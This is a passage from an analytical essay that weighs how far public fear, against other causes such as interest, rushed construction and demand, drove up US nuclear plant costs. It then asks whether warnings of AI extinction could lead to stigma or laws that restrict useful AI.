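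Fear can also raise costs without stopping any particular plant, as DuPont suggested. When worried citizens demand more safety, regulators order changes, some of them to half-built plants. Builders have to redo finished work, so the plant opens later and its owner pays interest for longer. The next utility sees the higher cost and orders a coal plant instead, even if the regulators, the builders and the utility itself are not afraid of nuclear power.

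The Office of Technology Assessment thought this happened, calling public worry "a principal reason" for the safety changes regulators imposed on existing reactors. One firm counted 145 new regulations during the 1970s. A plant starting construction in 1967 needed about 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt, while plants due for completion in 1982–85 averaged 21.6. Steel supports for a nuclear plant came to cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for an ordinary building, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures.

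But regulators had technical reasons for many of their demands. In 1971, calculations suggested that steam from an overheating core could keep out the emergency cooling water. Tests finished in 1978 showed that the cooling systems worked better than expected, but nobody could have known that in 1971. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission complained that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Even a public that did not fear radiation would have wanted these problems fixed.

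The industry's haste also made each new rule much more expensive to meet. A requirement that adds little to the cost of a reactor still being designed can be ruinous once the pipes are in place. If an unnecessary rule forces a builder to redo work that a more patient utility wouldn't have started yet, both fear and bad planning caused the expense.

Interest creates the same difficulty. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant in equal instalments at the end of each year, and pays 10 percent interest. The total is about $1.29 billion if construction takes 6 years and about $1.78 billion if it takes 12. The extra six years add nearly $500 million, whether the cause is frightened neighbours, a late delivery of pipes or a utility waiting for demand to pick up. At 5 percent interest, the same delay would add only about $190 million. Even if fear caused the whole delay, some $300 million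 of the added cost also depended on high interest rates, and there is no correct way to divide that sum between the two causes.

The example exaggerates the real burden when inflation is high, because much of the interest then only makes up for the falling value of money. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, with 7 percent inflation and 12 percent interest, stretching construction from 8 years to 12 raised the cost by about 10 percent after inflation. Utilities also chose some of the delays. Plants that received construction permits between 1971 and 1974 took an average of 120 months to build, and those that their owners deliberately delayed took about 10 months longer than the others.

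Two studies looked for the effect of politics by comparing states. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds a sharp rise in official scrutiny of nuclear plants around 1970, before the big accidents. Plants waited 9 percent longer for an operating licence when state involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher. On a ten-year wait that is about 11 months, which is substantial but far too little to explain why construction times doubled. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds higher construction costs for nuclear plants, but not for coal plants, in states with more pro-environmental politics. The comparison with coal makes local wages or weather a less likely explanation. Both results are correlations, and a state might intervene because of electricity bills or plants warming its rivers as well as radiation.

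### Did reactors have to get more expensive?

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some places and periods they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, which suggests that the American increase needs its own explanation.

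Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused the original paper of picking convenient data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a plant were built in one night. That objection matters here because, if fear does damage partly by causing delay, overnight costs leave out some of that damage.

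Even if Lovering and her colleagues are right, their result shows only that something went wrong specifically in America. Fear is one possible cause, and the fragmented industry is another. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, the researchers' own account of their work, identifies Three Mile Island as the turning point, after which delays grew and costs soared for the third of the American fleet then under construction. The accident may well explain why those plants became so expensive, but utilities had placed their last orders the year before it happened.

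Japan's experience is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of the bomb caused most of the US slowdown. Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, yet earlier research found that its nuclear construction costs, unlike those in the US, stayed stable from 1980 to 2011, partly thanks to supportive national policies.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the industry doubled the total capacity it had built. Engineers usually expect costs to fall by a few percent with each doubling. Reactors of the same standard design also became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and in three of four designs the first plant was the cheapest. Buying the same reactor repeatedly was evidently not enough to bring costs down, perhaps because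 the rest of each plant still differed.

The researchers then split the cost of one common design into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. An official database listed the growing number of safety rules among the causes, along with rework, constantly changing designs and low morale. A survey from the period of workers at six plants suggests that the work was badly organised. The workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and they attributed 27 percent of that lost time to missing tools and materials.

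Eash-Gates and her colleagues looked at safety more closely by modelling the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. This can't be taken as the share due to fear, because the data don't show how frightened anybody was. The building also accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and the split depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. Some inspections caught real defects, so 30 percent may be too high, but it also leaves out the cost of redesigning the building, which engineers did partly for safety.

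The experiment by Abdulla and colleagues, in which people chose less nuclear power when they saw its name, comes closest to measuring dread directly. But utilities, not ordinary Americans, chose the country's mix of power plants, and the experiment left out demand and interest rates, which utilities cared about.

### Chernobyl and the coal lobby

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, covers 34 countries that had at some point built a nuclear plant. It found that after the Chernobyl accident, which frightened the whole world, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7 per country, and by 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributed the fall to longer construction delays in democracies,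 and found a larger slowdown in democracies with big reserves of fossil fuels.

These estimates are weak evidence about the United States. A reactor that started up in 1986 had been ordered a decade or more earlier, and American utilities had ordered none since 1978. The number of usable American reactors kept rising after Chernobyl and peaked at 112 in 1990, according to the Energy Information Administration. Growth was bound to end then because the old orders had run out. Chernobyl may have discouraged new orders, but a count of working reactors cannot show whether it did.

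In the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, donations to congressional candidates from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies, though the estimate is imprecise. After the accident, members of Congress who had received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give more antinuclear speeches. If Makarin and colleagues are right, public fear gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity, and part of the fear's effect came through people who were protecting their incomes.

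The British data also include the only test in this research that covers weapons. The sponsored members turned against reactors without talking about nuclear weapons any more than before. But they had coal jobs to defend, and their speeches are weak evidence of what frightened their voters.

Other statistical work is scarce. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) counts only a handful of such studies. One of them, by Fuhrmann in 2012, tested the effects of accidents, energy security, proliferation and economic development, and found that countries built more reactors as they became richer. None of this research measures whether people associate reactors with bombs, so it can't show how much that association harmed the industry.

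### Popular, but still expensive

Public support for nuclear power recovered but construction barely did, which suggests that fear was not the main obstacle. Gallup found 62 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2010, but utilities began only two new projects between the 1990s and 2020, each with two reactors. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. In Georgia, the company that had cancelled Vogtle 3 and 4 in 1974 tried again and finished two reactors with the same names in 2023 and 2024. It had expected them to cost $14 billion, but by 2020 the estimate was $25 billion, or about $11,000 per kilowatt, and still rising.

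Fear of radiation doesn't obviously explain these overruns. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that crews on the two projects placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. They suggest gaps in skills and training and extra quality checks on factory-made sections as possible causes. Cheap natural gas and falling renewable energy prices have also made it harder for any reactor to compete.

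The need for new power has returned too, as data centres push up demand for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reported renewed interest abroad. Public support was at a record high in 2026, but two reactors at Vogtle are still the only large ones in operation that American utilities ordered after 1974.

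Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a large reactor takes many years to build and the present enthusiasm is recent. Politics could also still be an obstacle. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering warns that governments can turn people against nuclear power by forcing it through. Her example is the Bataan plant in the Philippines. President Marcos pushed it ahead without real public debate, and the country mothballed it two months after he lost power in 1986. Chernobyl happened at about the same time, so his unpopularity may not have been the only reason.

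Cost now looks like a bigger obstacle than public opinion, but past fear may be partly responsible for current costs. Rules from the 1970s can outlast the worries behind them, and an industry that stops building reactors can lose the skills to build them. The US industry went about 30 years without new orders. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that the industry could recover quickly if new orders came within five years, but that after ten years without any, recovery would be slow and "not at all certain".

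## Could extinction warnings do the same to useful AI?

Extinction warnings could lead to laws that restrict useful AI, but there is little sign so far that they discourage people from using it. More than a billion people use AI, and worries about jobs, children and war seem to influence the public more than talk of extinction does. The comparison with nuclear power also has an important weakness, because reactors and bombs are different machines, whereas the AI people find useful and the AI experts fear may be the same model, or one may be the other's successor.

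### Who fears an overreaction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a subject of serious study. In November 2023 he told Florence Read of the British website UnHerd that concern about AI might "overshoot". AI could then become so stigmatised that it would be "impossible for anybody to say anything positive about it", and a permanent ban might follow. He called this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised, and he wanted slightly more concern about it than there was.

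Part of Bostrom's reasoning is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology and then molecular nanotechnology come first, humanity has to survive both and then AI. If AI comes first and goes well, he thinks it would protect humanity from the other two. If each technology had, for illustration, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, but a 90 percent chance if AI came first.

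The answer changes if waiting makes AI safer. If AI built now had a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, and AI built after the other two had only a 5 percent chance, the odds of survival would be 70 percent if AI came first and about 77 percent if it came last. Bostrom conceded that people need time to prepare. His argument is a case against never building advanced AI, or waiting a thousand years for it, but not against a shorter delay.

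Louis Anslow added the comparison with nuclear power, which Bostrom had not mentioned, in The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*. He wrote that half a century of opposition to nuclear power had drastically reduced the world's supply of carbon-free energy. He also argued that fears about genetic engineering had done similar harm, while the danger from superintelligent AI was purely theoretical. His best point, which doesn't depend on this history, is that people who think extinction is at stake may stop weighing what they give up to avoid it, because almost any sacrifice seems worth making.

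Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) were more worried about lawmakers. Their paper from the pro-technology Abundance Institute, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describes how extinction became a mainstream topic in spring 2023, when one open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and another ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that AI can do real harm, but argue that extreme language can lead policymakers to adopt rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Yet one of their most sweeping examples has little to do with extinction. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI in many industries to protect people's economic security.

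James Lewis linked fear of AI more directly to the bomb in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He thinks nuclear war gave popular culture its model of technological catastrophe, through films such as *On the Beach* and *Godzilla*, and that this model now shapes fear of AI. A list of films is weak evidence for that claim. Lewis also warned that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy, but his main example was fear of unemployment rather than extinction.

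Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, has made this argument in two letters to readers. In one, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, he wrote that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. The students were taking courses designed by a company in which his fund had invested. The story is plausible, but it is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the technology, and he gave no figures.

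In the other letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng blamed oil companies for creating fear of reactors, and blamed that fear for millions of premature deaths from air pollution. The research by Makarin and colleagues on campaign donations partly supports him, but it shows fossil-fuel companies taking advantage of Chernobyl rather than creating the fear. Ng also treats fear as the main thing that stopped nuclear power, leaving out the slower growth in demand and the rising costs that had nearly ended American reactor orders before Three Mile Island.

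### Rhodes expects the panic to pass

Bostrom, Anslow and Ng did not cite Rhodes. In interviews since 2023, Rhodes has called much of the fear of AI a moral panic, but he expects people to get over it.

Rhodes sounded most impressed by AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2023, where he said it would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy" and that people had no idea what was coming. He thought governments should certainly pass laws to control it, as they had tried to do with nuclear weapons, with some success.

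Later that year, in Walker's interview *Richard Rhodes*, Rhodes compared the reaction to AI with earlier panics about novels, films, comic books, television and video games. He expected this one to settle down too, though he foresaw "real dilemmas" once people could no longer tell truth from fakes. The comic book panic is closer to Bostrom's worry than he made it sound. In the early 1950s a psychiatrist told Congress that comics made people violent, and the industry cleaned them up so thoroughly that, in Rhodes's view, it ruined them.

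Rhodes also told Walker that some antinuclear feeling came from fear of overpopulation rather than of the bomb or accidents. In the 1960s many people feared overpopulation, and supporters of nuclear power promised enough energy for everyone. According to Rhodes, documents show that a leader of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, turned against reactors because more electricity would bring more people to California and destroy its wilderness. If Rhodes is right, some opponents disliked nuclear power because they expected it to work. Many workers could also object to AI because they expect it to work.

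By 2026, when he was 89, Rhodes had also spoken to the employee book club at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* among his favourite books and has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Rhodes was calmer, telling Weinberg in *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* that people had expected every new technology to destroy the world. Preachers had called coal the "devil's excrement", and people had protested against cars. He said society then slowly builds legal, moral and cultural controls around a technology. His examples were technologies that spread despite the fears, and he left out nuclear power, which he had spent decades saying Americans feared too much.

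Rhodes's book about the bomb can also support the opposite of Bostrom's worry. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used it to ask why AI developers keep working on something they think might destroy civilisation. He concluded that someone will very probably build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons that scientists built the bomb.

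### The case for warning anyway

Some of the people who warn most loudly about extinction agree with Bostrom that never building advanced AI would be a disaster. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, as saying that the institute's leaders would regard it as "the worst catastrophe in history". But Bensinger thought that society was far more likely to underreact than to overreact, and said that realistic futures in which humanity survives usually include some overreaction, such as taking much too long to build AI. On this view, a delay in getting useful AI is a loss worth accepting, provided it isn't permanent.

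Mowshowitz put the chance of never building human-level AI at between 1 and 10 percent, assuming it is technically feasible and civilisation doesn't collapse first. He thought Bostrom and Bensinger disagreed mainly about how much alarm it takes to get governments to act. Bostrom also put more weight on the chance that a ban would last indefinitely. Rhodes's examples suggest that panics usually fade. Support for nuclear power recovered after a long decline, but the industry did not, so even a temporary stigma could do lasting damage.

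Mowshowitz also argued that the right amount of concern depends on how precisely society can respond. If governments can single out the dangerous systems, modest concern is enough. If they can manage only blunt measures, more concern is needed to get the necessary precautions. But blunt measures also do more damage to useful AI, which is a reason to be careful with warnings. Keeping quiet is also risky. Mowshowitz expected ordinary politics to produce plenty of worry about AI anyway, and feared that it would be about the wrong things.

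The psychologist Geoffrey Miller goes further, arguing that moral stigma could slow advanced AI more effectively than formal regulation, and that this would be good. In his account, researchers would leave a disgraced field, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would also become easier to pass. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons after people saw what mustard gas did in the First World War, and banned human cloning once people found it repugnant.

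This is a serious argument if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, because almost any safer outcome is better. But Miller expects the stigma to spread beyond advanced AI. He thinks job losses, sexual chatbots and AI-assisted violence will provoke the outrage, and all of these involve ordinary AI. He also expects the stigma to reach any large company that owns an AI laboratory. Miller and Bostrom therefore expect much the same process but disagree about whether to welcome it. Stigma might also drive out the most careful researchers, because those who care most about other people's disapproval would leave first, and they may be the ones most willing to take precautions.

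### A chatbot is not a reactor

A commercial reactor can't explode like the Hiroshima bomb because its fuel is too dilute. The industry could therefore answer one common fear truthfully, and governments could measure the difference between ordinary fuel and bomb material. AI has no equally clear boundary. Developers often build the next model by extending the methods behind the current one, and a model that helps a chemist make a medicine might also help someone make a poison. People who worry about today's AI because of what its successors might do aren't necessarily confused. Their worry is more like the concern about plutonium from reactors than the belief that a power plant could explode like a bomb, and better public information might not end it.

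A limit on computing power could serve as a substitute boundary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Bensinger's institute, proposed one in 2023, along with shutting down all large training runs. He wanted to lower the limit as developers learned to train models more efficiently. That makes sense if the aim is to keep capabilities down, but a model that is legal to train one year might be illegal to train a few years later.

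The two fears also rest on different evidence. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone built a commercial reactor, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast. This may make AI less frightening, since people have seen it cause extinction only in films. But the early worst-case reactor studies were forecasts too, and Slovic thought they had probably contributed to public fear. Anslow goes too far when he treats the lack of precedent as a reason to dismiss the danger, because human extinction could never have a precedent that people could point to.

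Fear did not stop governments from building nuclear weapons. At the peak in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 between them. Rhodes told Walker that neither side knew how many were enough, that a large arsenal brought prestige, and that the American armed services wanted nuclear missions because they brought larger budgets. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish all their nuclear weapons, but disagreed about Reagan's missile defence plan.

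Richard Wilson pointed out that nuclear power plants were easier to oppose than weapons, and the same could happen with AI. Residents can fight a data centre, and New York City could block ChatGPT in its schools, but neither has much say over a military system or a model that a company keeps for its own use. Yudkowsky's proposal allowed no exceptions for governments or armed forces, but it would need the consent of governments that kept their nuclear weapons despite decades of public dread. The stigma against poison gas is a more hopeful precedent because it did not destroy the chemical industry, though a gas attack is much easier to define than a dangerous AI model.

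AI also spread much faster than nuclear power. Rhodes cited the physicist Cesare Marchetti, who found that a new energy source takes about 50 years to reach 10 percent of the market and another 50 to reach half. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI had more than a billion users within about four years. DuPont thought people feared nuclear power partly because it was unfamiliar and they saw no need for it. Neither applies to people who use a chatbot every day, and they can stop using it whenever they like. But they have less control over an employer who replaces them with AI or a company that builds a data centre nearby, so they may like a chatbot without accepting AI in general.

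Public worry also can't raise a chatbot's costs in quite the way it raised a reactor's, because the chatbot's owner isn't paying interest on a half-built plant for a decade. Data centres are more like power stations in this respect, since local opposition can delay their construction.

Unlike American nuclear officials, who reassured the public and lost its trust, several heads of AI companies have talked openly about extinction. Critics quoted by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think these warnings are marketing, because they make the product sound powerful. If the critics are right, the warnings may even attract customers. Openness could also protect the companies' reputation for honesty if something goes wrong, but the public may then ask, as Tallarita does, why they built the technology.

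### What seems to move people

Robert Wiblin, of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in May 2023 that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate". Ng later cited a large British study that suggests otherwise. In it, a group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI, and the extinction message largely failed. Messages about the environment and AI in warfare worked better, and job losses and harm to children also moved people to act.

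Ng learned of the study from the blog AI Panic, and his account gives neither the size of the effects nor the wording of the messages. Still, the result counts against his own earlier letter, because if talk of extinction has little effect on the public, it probably isn't scaring many students away from AI. The study tested whether messages raise alarm, not whether they make people refuse useful AI, and someone could worry about extinction but still use a chatbot at work.

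Some of the other worries may be exaggerated. Ng thinks the public greatly overestimates the environmental damage from data centres, and that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs. If he is right, AI could acquire an undeserved stigma without further extinction warnings.

University enrolment is a rough check on his claim about students. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 percent, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Some students may also have had moral objections, but a shortage of jobs is enough to explain why many would choose another subject.

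Extinction warnings are more likely to lead to restrictions on useful AI through legislation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November the magazine Reason argued that this would criminalise AI that already exists.

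The bill has not become law, and Congress could narrow its definitions. But the dispute shows how a law against superintelligence could also restrict useful AI, because there is no clear boundary between useful and dangerous systems. This could happen even if the public did not particularly fear the models it already uses. A few convinced lawmakers could write such a bill, though they would need far wider support to pass it.

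A serious accident could make that support easier to find. After years of extinction warnings, people might treat a deadly AI accident as a sign of worse to come, even if the warnings had little effect on them at first. Slovic thought people treated reactor accidents this way.
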